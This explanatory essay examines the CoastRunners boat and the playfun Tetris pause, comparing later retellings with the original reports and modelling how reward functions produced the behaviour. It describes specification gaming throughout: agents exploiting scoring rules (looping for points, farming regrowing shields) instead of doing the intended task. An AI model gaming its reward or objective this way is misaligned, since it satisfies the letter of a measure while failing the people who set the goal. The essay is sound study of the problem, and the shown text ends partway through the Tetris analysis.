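# The CoastRunners boat and the Tetris program that paused: what happened and what retellings add

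## The two programs and the claims later made about them

The CoastRunners boat and the Tetris program that paused are two often repeated stories about computers playing video games. In each, a program did well by some measure but badly at the game itself. Both stories come from written reports by the people who did the work, and retellings of both have added details that those people never reported.

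OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a program trained to play CoastRunners, a motorboat racing game, with the game's score as the measure of success. Instead of finishing the race, the boat circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets repeatedly. It outscored human players even though it kept crashing and catching fire. In the version a reader is likely to have heard, the program weighed the fire against the points and decided that the points were worth it.

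The Tetris story is three years older. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes playfun, a program Murphy wrote to play games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a home console of the 1980s. In Tetris the player must fit falling pieces into complete rows. Playfun completed none. It paused the game just before the piece that would have ended it, and left it paused. The popular version adds that the program saw it could not win and concluded that the only winning move is not to play. That line does appear in the paper, but as Murphy's own remark.

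Both events are real, and only the additions are in dispute. The Tetris paper invites some doubt because Murphy dated it 1 April and published it at SIGBOVIK, a conference for joke research in computer science. But he assured that audience that the work was "100% real", and he put his source code and videos of the results online. *Teaching AI Systems to Behave* (2017), a New York Times article, gives an account of the boat from outside OpenAI. It describes a demonstration that Amodei gave in the company's San Francisco offices, with the same endless circles, collisions and fires.

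### Learning from reward, and looking ahead

An agent is a program that chooses actions in a game or other environment. "Chooses" here means only that the program outputs one of several available actions at each step. A strong chess program chooses its moves in this sense, and so does a program that picks moves at random.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent receives a description of the current situation and chooses an action. The environment then changes, and a rule called the reward function scores the result as a number. Over many rounds, the training procedure adjusts the agent so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in AI systems, gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot receives positive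 reward for actions that bring the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over the long run. If a game yields rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the target is the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …. An action that earns nothing at once can therefore become more likely if points tend to follow later. An event that the reward function leaves out does not affect the sum, however much it would matter to a person watching. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the action (or the odds of each action) for every situation the agent may meet.

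*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Many writers call this reward hacking. In one of the paper's examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The arm turned the red block upside down where it lay, which raised that face and was much easier than lifting and stacking the block.

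Both names suggest cheating, but the definition requires only a stated objective, an intended outcome and a gap between the two. Krakovna and colleagues trace such behaviour to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. They point out that the upside-down block is a good sign for a researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can increase a given number. Dharna and colleagues roughly divide the cases into those where the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing and those where the rule is reasonable but a bug or omission in the environment lets the agent get round the task. They put the boat in the first group and acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy.

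A program can also play a game without any training by reward. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, describes a two-part design from the first years of computer chess. A search function looks ahead, much as many human players do in their heads, and an evaluation function scores each position the search reaches. In this look-ahead search, the program tries a candidate move from the present position, simulates what would follow, scores the outcome, and returns to the present position to try the next candidate. It then compares the results and plays the best move. Alan Turing proposed such a design for chess in a 1952 paper, and Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also used it.

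Returning to the start is easy in chess, where a few lines of code can hold the whole position. It is harder in a console game, because the rules are buried in the program on the cartridge. An emulator solves this problem by imitating the console exactly in software, so that the same button presses from the same starting moment always lead to the same result. It can also save any moment of play and restore it later. A program can therefore play on for some seconds, look at what happened, and go back, which is the "time travel" in the full title of Murphy's paper. Murphy did not consider it novel to judge a move by where it leads, and remarked that chess programs do the same.

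The two programs chose their actions in different ways. OpenAI described the boat's driver as a reinforcement-learning agent and did not mention it simulating future moves. On that description, circling became likely because points had followed it during training. Such a policy need not represent the end of the race or any comparison between racing and staying in the lagoon. Playfun ran a set of possible futures through the emulator before each step, and Murphy thought the approaching end of the game probably appeared in some of them. It had not learned to pause by losing many games of Tetris, since Murphy was reporting the first time he ran it on a brief recording of his own play.

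A phrase that is reasonable for one program can therefore be baseless for the other. "It saw the end coming" has a literal basis in playfun, which ran a simulation in which the game ended, but nobody has reported anything comparable inside the boat's driver. "It found out by trial and error that this pays" suits the boat but misdescribes the Tetris pause.

Both programs learned something, so the difference between them is not whether they learned. Playfun inferred its objective function, the measure of progress it used to score futures, from a recording of a person playing. Some programs also combine both approaches. Plaat explains that DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, combined deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with a many-layered neural network) with a form of look-ahead search. To know which description fits a program,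 one has to read how its makers say it worked.

### Added intent, misattribution and three verdicts

Retellings often add two kinds of detail. The first is intent, meaning a wish, a choice or a line of reasoning that is not in the original report. In a typical example from the humour site Cracked, the *Tetris* program "concluded that the best move was to simply pause the game and give up". The New York Times similarly described the boat as "far too interested" in the green objects that carried points.

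The original accounts also use language that suggests intent. OpenAI wrote of a reward function that encourages an agent to "subvert its environment". Murphy, discussing another game in which playfun kept pausing, suggested that "it knows all the futures are bad". A later writer who repeats these phrases adds no intent unless the retelling goes further than its source did.

Misattribution means crediting a result to the wrong person, organisation or method. It can be partial. Kotaku Australia correctly named Murphy as the man behind the Tetris program, playfun, but wrongly said he used high scores to teach it. The program tracked many values in the console's memory, and the score was at most one of them.

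Neither label shows whether an added claim is true. To judge that, it helps to compare each claim with the original report and give one of three verdicts. A claim is contradicted if it is incompatible with something the original authors reported. It is unsupported if nothing they reported rules it out or gives a reason to believe it; such a claim may still be correct, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere. It is fair shorthand if it states what they reported more briefly or loosely without giving the reader a false belief about what happened.

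To illustrate how these work, suppose two students publish a short report about a model railway. They trained a program to drive the train and gave it one point for each pass over a sensor at the station, hoping it would drive full laps of the track. The train made full laps in ten of forty runs. In the other thirty, it rocked back and forth over the sensor, and in two of those it derailed.

A journalist then writes that the train never completed a lap. The ten good runs contradict this. A blogger writes that the program had decided the points were worth a derailment. The students recorded derailments and points, but nothing that shows the program weighed one against the other, so the claim is unsupported. Further experiments might change that verdict, such as a set of runs in which the train loses points for derailing. A third writer says the train learned to shuttle to and fro for points.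 "For points" is loose, but a reader who takes the sentence at face value will picture exactly what the students saw, so it is fair shorthand. If someone else credits the result to a neural network built by a robotics company, the sentence needs two verdicts. The claim about the company is contradicted because the students wrote the program, and the claim about the neural network is unsupported because they did not describe their method.

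Real retellings divide in the same way, often within a single article. Cracked's writer also credited playfun with great success at Super Mario Bros. "with no guidance". Murphy's paper contradicts this. The program took both its measure of progress and its set of button presses from a recording of a human player, and Murphy spent about six weekends on one difficult stretch of the game's second level.

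Unsupported claims are harder to spot because they usually sound like background. In *When Artificial Intelligence Goes Nuts*, Meigs wrote that a CoastRunners player does not have to cross the finish line to win. According to The New York Times, the winner is the boat with the most points that also crosses the line. These cannot both be right, and OpenAI's post does not settle the question, since Clark and Amodei described only the goal "as understood by most humans" and how the score works. Even Dharna and colleagues, who set out to verify the anecdotes they collected, mistakenly call CoastRunners an Atari game, as does the textbook supplement Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025). The original post does not mention Atari.

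Much of the retelling is fair. Meigs writes that the boat's agent had a single incentive, to rack up as many points as possible, which explains the reward function in plain words and distorts nothing important. Krakovna and colleagues tell the boat's story in two sentences, without mentioning a fire or attributing a wish to the boat, and still make the point about badly chosen rewards.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the boat case as *Incident 65*. An automatically generated classification in that entry places it under AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", perhaps because no closer heading was available. Read literally, that label conflicts with the original report, because the boat's agent was increasing a score that OpenAI's researchers had chosen as the measure of success. Another label in the same entry classifies the case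 as a specification problem, which fits what the researchers wrote.

The most widely repeated phrases are also the hardest to judge, because they can be read in two ways. *How AI Agents Cheat*, a blog post, quotes the common short version of the Tetris story, in which the program "paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing". This is accurate if "to avoid losing" describes the effect of the pause, but if it describes the program's reason for pausing, it needs support from the way playfun worked. "The boat chose to burn" is ambiguous in a similar way. The agent chose every turn of the wheel in the technical sense, whether or not the boat was on fire, but the retelling adds that it chose the burning itself.

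## Did the CoastRunners boat choose to burn?

Clark and Amodei mentioned the fire in half a sentence of the post they published on 21 December 2016. The rest of their account is about points, targets and an unfinished race. Whether the boat "chose to burn" depends on how the fire was connected to those things, and they wrote almost nothing about that.

### The record from 2016

OpenAI had recently started running experiments with Universe, its software for training and measuring agents, and CoastRunners was one of the games. The player earns points for hitting targets along the route, but not for getting further around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect progress, and they included the game in an internal racing benchmark.

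That assumption was reasonable for players who stay on the route, since a boat that has hit many targets has usually travelled a long way. But in the lagoon, the agent drove in a large circle that brought it back to the same three targets each time just as they reappeared.

Clark and Amodei reported that the resulting score was higher than a boat can reach by completing the course in the normal way, and on average 20 percent higher than the scores of human players. The 20 percent figure applies only to the comparison with human players, who may have scored well below the best possible in a normal race.

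"Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild" mentions the fire only once, as a concession. The agent got its higher score "despite repeatedly catching on fire, crashing into other boats, and going the wrong way".

The post mentions reinforcement learning but doesn't name the algorithm. It doesn't give the number of runs behind the average, the number of human players, the length of a game or the value of a target. It also doesn't explain what sets the boat on fire, how long it burns, or whether a burning boat slows down or loses points. A short post about a badly chosen reward didn't need these details, but without them readers can't tell from the post whether burning hurt the agent's score, helped it or made no difference.

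The three remedies Clark and Amodei proposed give some idea of what they thought had gone wrong. All were ways of getting the boat to race, and none addressed the fire. An agent could imitate human players, most of whom would try to complete the course. People could evaluate the agent's play, and Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of this feedback might have prevented the circling. Or an agent could learn from many similar games that finishing usually matters.

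### When circling beats finishing

A calculation with invented numbers shows why training would favour the lagoon. Suppose a game lasts at most 240 seconds and each target is worth 100 points. A boat that races round the course collects 10,000 points, and its game ends at the finish line. A boat in the lagoon hits three targets on each six-second circle, earning 300 points. In 240 seconds it completes 40 circles and scores 12,000 points.

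More generally, let a circle contain k targets worth p points each and take c seconds, and let the game last T seconds. The circling boat scores about kpT/c. If a finishing boat scores F, circling wins when

kpT/c > F, or equivalently T > Fc/(kp).

With the invented numbers, the threshold is 200 seconds (10,000 × 6/300). In a three-minute game with the same reward function, the circling boat would get only 9,000 points, so finishing would be the better policy.

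The layout of the course matters as much as the length of the game. If the three targets took ten seconds to reappear, the boat could collect its 300 points only 24 times in 240 seconds, for 7,200 points. Dharna and colleagues make the same point about the real game, asking whether the agent would have circled forever if the targets had been in slightly different places or the track had had no lagoon, and answering "Likely not". They advise examining a reward function together with the environment in which an agent will pursue it.

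In this example, the boat scores more by looping than by finishing the race, without anything catching fire. This requires only that the targets reappear and that the boat has enough time to keep hitting them.

### Four parts the fire could have played

A side effect is a result of an action that does not help raise the agent's score. If it lowers the score, but the agent's behaviour still earns more than any available alternative, the side effect is a tolerated drawback. A means raises the score by helping to bring about whatever earns the points. An end is something the reward function directly rewards.

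To see how these differ, suppose the boat in the invented game clips a wall and catches fire on every fourth circle. A wider circle would avoid the wall but take eight seconds, so the boat could complete only 30 circles and score 9,000 points.

If burning has no effect on the boat, it still scores 12,000, and the fire is a harmless side effect. If burning slows the boat so that every fourth circle takes seven seconds, it completes 38 circles and scores 11,400. The fire then lowers the score by 600 points, but training still favours the burning loop because the wider circle and the finished race both earn less.

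If a burning boat went faster, so that every fourth circle took five seconds, the boat would complete 41 circles and score 12,300. The fire would then be a means, because it would get the boat to the targets sooner. If burning didn't change the speed but the game awarded 50 points each time the boat caught fire, the fire would be an end, and ten fires would bring the score to 12,500.

A spectator would see much the same thing in all four games. The boat would go in circles, burn on every fourth one, and outscore the boats that race. The spectator would need to know how many points the boat would score on the same loop without the fire to tell the games apart.

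The word "harmless" here refers only to the score. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) describes a simulation that shows how much damage a measure can leave out. David Ackley and Michael Littman built a virtual world in which simulated organisms inherited their likes and dislikes. Many of them came to like trees, which hid them from predators. As they grew older, they learned to stay so close to the trees that they ran out of food and starved. This happened after the age at which they reproduced, so evolution never selected against it. Fire could likewise have damaged the boat without lowering the agent's score.

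Elsewhere in their post, Clark and Amodei imagined an agent trained on many racing games in which driving off the road carries a small penalty. They suggested that it might wrongly treat driving off the road as unimportant in a new setting where the stakes are higher. They did not suggest that CoastRunners had a similar penalty for catching fire.

Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in the combat game StarCraft II in which agents scored points by a strange-looking means. Researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units' health or shields, and some of the enemies could regrow their shields. Instead of finishing those enemies off, the agents learned to wait for them to recover before damaging them again. The recovery let the agents score more points, though someone watching might think they scored well despite it.

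### How to find out which it was

To help separate these cases, experimenters could remove fire from CoastRunners, make it lower the score, or make it raise the score, and train a new agent after each change.

| Part played by the fire | What would have to be true | What the experiments would show |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless side effect | The loop earns the same with or without fire | Without fire, the loop and its score stay the same |
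| Tolerated cost | Fire lowers the score, but avoiding it would lower the score more | Without fire, the score rises; with a large enough penalty for fire, the agent changes its behaviour |
| Means | Fire helps the boat to hit targets sooner or more often | Without fire, the score falls; if the boat gets the same help without burning, fires become rarer |
| End | The reward function pays for fire directly | Without the payment, the agent has less reason to burn; with a larger payment, it burns more |

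A penalty would also make fire count against the agent's score. In the invented game where burning does not affect the boat's speed, if each of the ten fires deducts d points, the loop earns 12,000 − 10d, while finishing the race earns 10,000. Circling remains the better policy until the penalty reaches 200 points per fire. If the boat could steer the same tight circle without touching the wall, a one-point penalty should be enough to make a well-trained agent avoid the flames. We therefore can't tell how an agent would behave if fire were penalized from its indifference to fire when there is no penalty.

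It would be useful to compare the original agent with one trained with a bonus for burning, which would probably learn to hit the wall at every opportunity. If the original agent burned much less often, its fires would look more like accidents of fast driving than something it steered towards.

Researchers have run this sort of test on other agents. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent trained to play Pokémon Red with a reward for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen. It got stuck in a part of the first town with animated water and flowers, because the animations kept producing "new" screens. Its developer, Whidden, raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. This was good evidence that the reward from the animations had kept it there. Clark and Amodei reported no comparable change to the boat's fire.

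*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention using a similar idea. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if a different action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed. In the paper's example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to burn the garage if he were going to get the money anyway. He knew he would destroy the car but did not intend to, because he would still want to light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

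In the invented game, the same test gives different results for points and fire. If a boat that finishes the race were guaranteed 12,000 points, circling would lose its advantage, so the agent intends the points. In the version where burning slows boats down, guaranteeing that boat a fire instead would still leave finishing worse than circling, so the agent does not intend the fire. The result changes in the version where burning makes the boat faster. Suppose that boat could also drive the loop without catching fire, scoring 12,000 points instead of 12,300. Guaranteeing it a fire would give it the extra speed and close the gap, so by this definition the agent intends to burn.

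Because it is hard to inspect what an agent represents, Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version of the test, which fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to CoinRun, a game in which the player crosses a level to collect a coin. In earlier experiments, researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin right in front of the agent, it still went to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not, on its own, a sufficient reason for the agent's behaviour. A second agent, trained with coins in many different places, changed course when the coin moved.

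The CoinRun result is also a reason to retrain the boat's agent after each change to the game, as well as testing the finished one. A finished policy may repeat an old routine that no longer earns reward. If experimenters removed fire from CoastRunners and the old policy kept circling, the fire might have been irrelevant, or the policy might have been unable to adapt. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with their main definition only for agents that respond optimally to every such change and that change their policy only when they gain by it. An agent trained on one version of one boat race is unlikely to meet that standard. Retraining would show which behaviour the altered game rewards, while testing the old policy would show what that policy responds to.

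### What "despite" allows

Without such experiments, a reader has only the 2016 wording to go on. Clark and Amodei wrote "despite", so they evidently expected burning and crashing to go with a bad score. Their sentence fits a case where the fire lowered the score but the loop still outscored the alternatives. It fits equally well if the fire was a harmless side effect that looked damaging but didn't change the score.

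"Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild" says the agent got its high score "despite repeatedly catching on fire," and "despite" is an odd word for something that helped. If the researchers had found that burning made the boat faster, they would naturally have written that the agent won partly *by* catching fire. The phrase "a strategy of catching fire" makes that claim, because a strategy is a way of getting something, so the phrase implies that the fire helped win the points.

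Still, Clark and Amodei's "despite" is not a measurement, and they may have been wrong to use it, as the StarCraft spectator would have been. Going the wrong way, which is also on their list, was probably part of the method, because a boat that turns in a full circle has to point the wrong way for some of it. So "a strategy of catching fire" is unsupported rather than contradicted. There is more evidence against the idea that fire was an end in itself, because they said the player earns points by hitting targets and never mentioned a second source of points, such as a bonus for burning.

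### How the fire fared in retellings

Amodei retold the story seven months after the post without mentioning the fire. In an interview about the problem of specifying goals (Wiblin, 2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*), he described the lagoon, the targets and the race that the boat never finished. He called the looping "the correct solution" because it earned the most points.

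Amodei also told Wiblin that the targets "give you turbo", so the boat goes faster and faster. The post doesn't mention this. A faster boat gets round the circle sooner and hits more targets, so the turbo has a clear connection to the points, which is the kind of evidence needed to call something a means. Nobody involved has described such a connection for the fire. The turbo might help to explain the fire, since a faster boat in a small lagoon presumably hits more things, but that is a guess, and Amodei did not make the link.

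Later in the same answer, he discussed what he called negative side effects. He explained that a reward function that refers to only a few things in a very large environment leaves an agent many ways to do something destructive. The designer has left out the "10,000 other things" that people care about. He did not use the burning boat as an example, though it would have fit.

The following month Cade Metz reported on Amodei's demonstration for The New York Times and wrote that the boat "went point-crazy". Metz did attribute a desire to the boat, but it was a desire for points, and he presented the flames as one mishap among several.

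In an article on specification gaming published by DeepMind (2020), Krakovna and colleagues describe the boat as a case of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent extra rewards on the way to a goal. They explain that a reward for hitting green blocks changed the optimal policy, the one that earns the most reward, to circling and hitting the same blocks. That reward is enough to explain the circling without the fire.

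Christian's book told the boat's story to a wider public in the same year. The TDS team's *Brian Christian* (2021), the description of a podcast episode with him, states that the looping "required it to ram into obstacles". Clark and Amodei had reported only that the boat crashed while scoring, not that it had to crash to score. The description also mentions "an essentially unlimited number of bonus points", but the boat's average lead of 20 percent over human players suggests that something, perhaps a time limit, ended each game.

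Other writers kept the original meaning, that the boat scored well despite catching fire. Meigs quoted the 2016 sentence, and Dharna and colleagues reprinted it in August 2026. Broadview Press paraphrased it in 2025, writing that the agent crashed, caught fire and reversed direction, "yet still" scored about 20 percent higher than people. Readers will correctly understand "yet still" to mean the same as "despite".

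### Clark's speech of 2025

The hardest retelling to judge comes from Clark, who co-wrote the post. In October 2025 he spoke about the boat at a conference in Berkeley, and he published the speech in his newsletter as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). In his account, the boat drove through a high-score barrel, turned hard, bounced off some walls and then "set itself on fire so it could run over the high score barrel again". In the next sentence, he said that the boat "was willing to keep setting itself on fire" and to keep circling as long as this got it the high score it was after.

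"So it could" presents the burning as a way for the boat to reach the barrel again, while "willing to" presents it as a harm the boat tolerated for the sake of the score. Both remarks could be true of the same fire only if some of its effects helped the boat and others hurt it, and Clark described neither kind.

The verb also changed. In 2016 the boat was "catching on fire", but by 2025 it was setting itself on fire, which suggests that it acted on purpose. The three targets had also become a single barrel, and the large circle had become a hard turn.

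Clark's later words deserve some weight because he co-wrote the original post and may have seen many more runs than it described. A participant can also supply a missing fact years later, as Amodei did with the turbo. If Clark had said that a burning boat accelerates, or that the game returned it to the barrel after a fire, that would have been evidence that burning was a means to a higher score. But he gave no such detail. He was retelling the post to introduce an argument about the dangers of AI, and he referred his audience to it for the facts.

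"So it could" can also be read more charitably. People often attach a purpose to a whole series of events when it belongs to only some of them. If someone says that a friend queued for three hours and got soaked so she could see a match, nobody supposes that getting soaked helped her get in. Clark may likewise have meant that the whole manoeuvre, including the fire, led back to the barrel, which would agree with the post. But a listener who hasn't read the post can't know that and will probably take his words literally.

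In a preamble to the speech, Clark said that his argument did not depend on whether AI systems are truly self-aware. This makes "willing" somewhat easier to defend, since he could have meant it as a description of behaviour. But it does not support "so it could", because whether the fire helped the boat reach the barrel depends on how the game works, whether or not the program has an inner life.

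### How far "willing to burn" reaches

The best defence of "willing to burn" starts from Clark and Amodei's report that the boat repeatedly caught fire and the agent kept circling. The trained policy was "willing" in the sense that fire did not stop the behaviour that led to it. People use the word this way about software without misleading anyone. A driver may say that a route planner is willing to use toll roads, meaning that it does not rule out a route because of a toll. The word also supports a modest prediction about the boat, that another fire would not have stopped the circling.

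This defence is stronger under a distinction from law. Ward and colleagues distinguish direct intent, where a person wants the outcome, from indirect intent, which also covers the almost certain side effects of what the person wants. By that broader standard, Bob did intend to destroy Alice's car. A defender of Clark's phrase could argue that the boat's agent also indirectly intended to burn, since the boat regularly caught fire while looping.

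The comparison fails because Bob expected the car to burn and went ahead. Nothing in the 2016 post shows that the boat's agent predicted fires or that its actions depended on them. Amodei told Wiblin that Universe connected agents to games through the pixels on the screen, so the flames were probably part of the agent's input. An experimenter could test whether they affected its output by erasing the flames from the image, leaving the rest of the game alone, and checking whether the boat steered differently.

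"Willing" also tends to suggest giving something up. If a route planner has no information about tolls and sends drivers down toll roads, it would be odd to call it willing to pay. If burning did not lower the boat's score, its agent was in the same position. Even if burning did lower the score, the record does not support Clark's suggestion that the boat would go on burning for as long as it got the high score. In the invented game, a penalty of more than 200 points per fire would have made racing the better policy.

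"Willing to burn" is fair shorthand for a boat that kept circling after it caught fire, but the claim that the program weighed the flames against the points is unsupported. "Chose to burn" is harder to defend because it implies that the agent selected the fire. The agent selected steering movements, which training had made likely because they led to targets. It could have chosen the fire only if the fire affected which movements it selected, and neither Clark nor Amodei has reported that it did.

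## How playfun came to pause Tetris

Murphy published a long description of playfun's method, many of the arbitrary constants he had chosen, and the source code, which is far more than Clark and Amodei published about their boat. Readers can use this material to trace most of the cause of the Tetris pause. They can't trace all of it because Murphy wrote only a few words about why playfun paused Tetris, though he explained at some length why it kept pausing another game, Bubble Bobble.

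Playfun was one of a pair of programs, and the other, learnfun, ran first. In *Learnfun and Playfun*, the abstract of a talk, Murphy described a simple program that deduces what "winning" is by watching a human play, and a second program that searches for the button presses that "win" the most. The quotation marks are Murphy's, and they are needed for Tetris because the quantities learnfun picked out there had little to do with playing well.

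### What learnfun took from a recording

The Nintendo console has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, and each byte holds a whole number from 0 to 255. Because memory was so limited, programmers usually kept each important fact about a game in a fixed place. In Super Mario Bros., one byte holds the number of lives, another holds the current world, and a third holds the current level.

Murphy's recording of himself playing Super Mario Bros. was 4,000 frames long, a little over a minute at 60 frames a second. Learnfun then examined the memory at each frame. It did not use the picture or the sound, and Murphy did not specify what any byte stood for. Its only assumption was that a player who is winning makes some value in memory go up.

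A single byte is often a poor guide to progress. In Super Mario Bros., the fourth level of World 1 leads to the first level of World 2, so the level byte drops from 4 to 1 even though the player has advanced. Murphy therefore compared several bytes in order of importance, the way we alphabetize words letter by letter. If the world comes first and the level second, (2, 1) is higher than (1, 4), because the level counts only when the worlds are equal.

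This is a lexicographic ordering, which compares two snapshots of memory using an ordered list of memory locations. The snapshot with the smaller byte at the first listed location where they differ is the lower of the two, whatever the later locations contain. The list can include unrelated bytes, such as the world, the number of lives and part of the score.

Learnfun started each ordering with an empty list, then repeatedly picked a suitable location at random and added it to the end until none remained. A location was suitable if adding it broke at least one tie that the earlier locations had left and did not make the ordering fall anywhere in the stretch of play learnfun was examining.

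Requiring an ordering never to fall during a whole recording can exclude useful values, such as Mario's horizontal position, which falls when he sometimes has to step back to get round an obstacle. Murphy therefore had learnfun build 50 orderings from the whole recording and three from each tenth of it. It built others from frames spaced 100, 250 or 1,000 apart, where a brief step back is less likely to show.

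Each ordering then received a weight. Learnfun listed all the different values the ordering had taken during the recording, from lowest to highest, and expressed any moment's value as a position on that list between 0 and 1. The weight was

position at the last frame − position at the first frame.

An ordering that began at the bottom and finished at the top got a weight close to 1. One that finished where it began or lower got 0, which removed it from consideration. Murphy first programmed this step wrongly and noticed only while writing the paper. He called the effect of correcting it "a huge breakthrough".

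By this measure, a clock is almost perfect. Games keep many internal counters, including frame counts and the "music cursor", which tracks the place in the music. A byte that counts frames returns to 0 about every four seconds, but a second byte that counts those returns can go in front of it, as the world number goes in front of the level number. Together the two bytes rise steadily from the first frame to the last. Murphy described an ideal ordering in those terms, although a clock measures only the passing of time.

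A reader called Patashu spotted the problem within weeks. In an April 2013 forum thread, *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher*, Patashu suggested giving less and less weight to values that rise however well or badly the game is going. Patashu then objected to this idea because such a value might stop rising while the player's character is dying, which would make it useful for telling good play from bad. If a clock runs until the game is over, giving weight to it favours anything that keeps the game from ending.

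### Pieces of human play

The orderings let playfun compare moments, but it still needed button presses to try. The controller's eight buttons allow 256 combinations on each frame. Murphy first had the program try all 256 and keep whichever looked best one frame later. At best, Mario twitched in place, because a single frame of input rarely changes anything on the next frame. A high jump requires holding the button for 40 or 50 frames.

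Murphy addressed this by reusing the human player's button presses. Learnfun split the recorded presses into motifs of ten frames, or a sixth of a second, and counted how often each occurred. Playfun then combined motifs into longer sequences, using common motifs more often. In Super Mario Bros., many motifs amount to holding right, with or without jumping.

A motif contains button presses but no information about what was on the screen at the time. In many games, the start button begins the game from a menu and pauses it during play. If someone presses start on a menu while learnfun is recording motifs, playfun can later use the same press to pause in the middle of the game, even if the person never paused.

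Learnfun began with the first button press in the recording, so a game that needs only one brief press of start might contribute no motif containing start. Bubble Bobble needs two presses, and the second went into the motifs. Murphy reported the same result for Tetris, which has several menu screens.

### How playfun chose its next ten frames

Playfun kept 40 futures. A future in this sense is a planned sequence of button presses between 50 and 800 frames long, or about 0.8 to 13 seconds. Playfun filled 35 of them with motifs in proportion to their weights and the other five without regard to the weights. It then repeated the following round for as long as it ran:

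1. It saved the current moment of play.
2. It removed the first ten frames from every future and used them as candidates for its next step. If some candidates were identical, it added random motifs to bring the number back to 40.
3. For each candidate, it returned to the saved moment, played the ten frames, and simulated every future from the position that followed.
4. It compared the memory at the end of each simulation with the memory at the start of the round, using learnfun's orderings.
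5. It played the best candidate for good, then replaced some futures and lengthened the ones that had become too short.

With 40 candidates and 40 futures, each round took 1,600 simulations to choose a sixth of a second of play. Murphy needed about an hour on a powerful desktop computer to produce 16 seconds of output.

Playfun gave each candidate what Murphy called an optimistic score, which was based on the futures in which the objectives went up and was never negative. Murphy outlined the score without giving a formula, but a simple version would add up the gains from every future that ended better than it began and count the rest as zero.

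Murphy had arrived at optimism by experiment. An earlier version judged a step partly by the worst of several random futures, which made Mario jump cleanly over enemies but hesitate in front of pits. Murphy came to think this was a mistake, because a program that controls the buttons never has to follow a bad sequence if it has kept a better one. He therefore stored the futures from one round to the next so that playfun could carry out a good one after finding it.

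Playfun also scored each future by adding up its results after all 40 candidate steps, and this total included losses. A future spent walking left when everything valuable was on the right would score badly after almost any step. In each round, playfun discarded the five worst futures and replaced another seven with altered copies of the best one.

To make a copy, playfun cut off the second half of the best future and replaced it with new motifs. One time in seven, it also swapped left with right, up with down, A with B, and start with select throughout. Playfun also raised a motif's weight if the game seemed to progress after the motif was used, and lowered it if the game seemed to go backwards.

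### What a game over was worth

A lost game affects these two scores differently. If a future ends in a game over and many values in memory return to where they started, that counts against the future, and playfun may discard it. But the future adds zero to the optimistic score of the step that led to it, so the step loses only what the future could have added.

When playfun chooses its next ten frames, it therefore treats a disaster as no worse than a small setback, and it avoids danger only to the extent that danger cuts off gains. For example, a step that leads to ruin in 39 of its 40 futures and to a very good result in the other can beat a step whose 40 futures all turn out slightly better than nothing.

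Playfun's behavior in other games fits this description. After finally getting through the second level of Super Mario Bros., Mario jumped straight into the first pit of the third. Murphy believed this was the best future available, because dying set Mario back by only one screen and the number of lives was not part of the objective. In Pac-Man, playfun ran into the ghosts once the last dots were too far away to reach in any future it considered. In Bubble Bobble, it wasted its early lives because dying quickly returned the dinosaur to its corner.

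A death that is obvious to a player can be hard to detect in memory. Murphy noted that little changes when Mario dies until the game shows the next screen and puts him back at a checkpoint. The longest future therefore had to last longer than this delay for playfun to avoid death properly. Murphy disliked choosing a maximum length on this basis because it meant building in knowledge about a particular game.

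### The Tetris run

Murphy used the settings he had developed for Super Mario Bros. and did not tune them for Tetris. The first fifth of his recording consisted of menus. Playfun began by repeatedly entering a menu and returning to the title screen, and took several seconds to start a game.

The pieces then fell more or less naturally, since the game drops them by itself, but Murphy called their placement "idiotic—worse than random". He thought the score probably caused this. Placing a piece earns a few points, which would count as progress, so playfun had an incentive to place pieces quickly but not to fit them together.

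Other values in memory may have had the same effect. Data Crystal's *Tetris (NES, Nintendo)/RAM map*, a list of what the game keeps at each memory location, includes a count of all the pieces since the console was switched on and a separate count for each of the seven shapes. These counts go up as new pieces arrive, whether or not the player completes a row. Murphy did not report whether learnfun's orderings used them.

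Completing rows earns much more. Data Crystal's *Tetris (NES, Nintendo)/ROM map* lists 40 points for one row and 1,200 for four at once. But an ordering records only which of two moments is higher. The simplest scoring method that Murphy described adds the weights of the orderings that have risen, so a gain of 1,200 points counts the same as a gain of one. Playfun would then gain nothing extra by waiting for a row, even if one of its futures completed it.

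Playfun simulated only short futures, which probably made things worse. The longest lasted 13 seconds. At the slowest speed, a piece drops one row every 48 frames, according to Data Crystal, so it takes about 15 seconds to cross an empty field of 20 rows if nobody speeds it up. For most of the game, the consequences of a badly placed piece came well after the end of any future playfun simulated.

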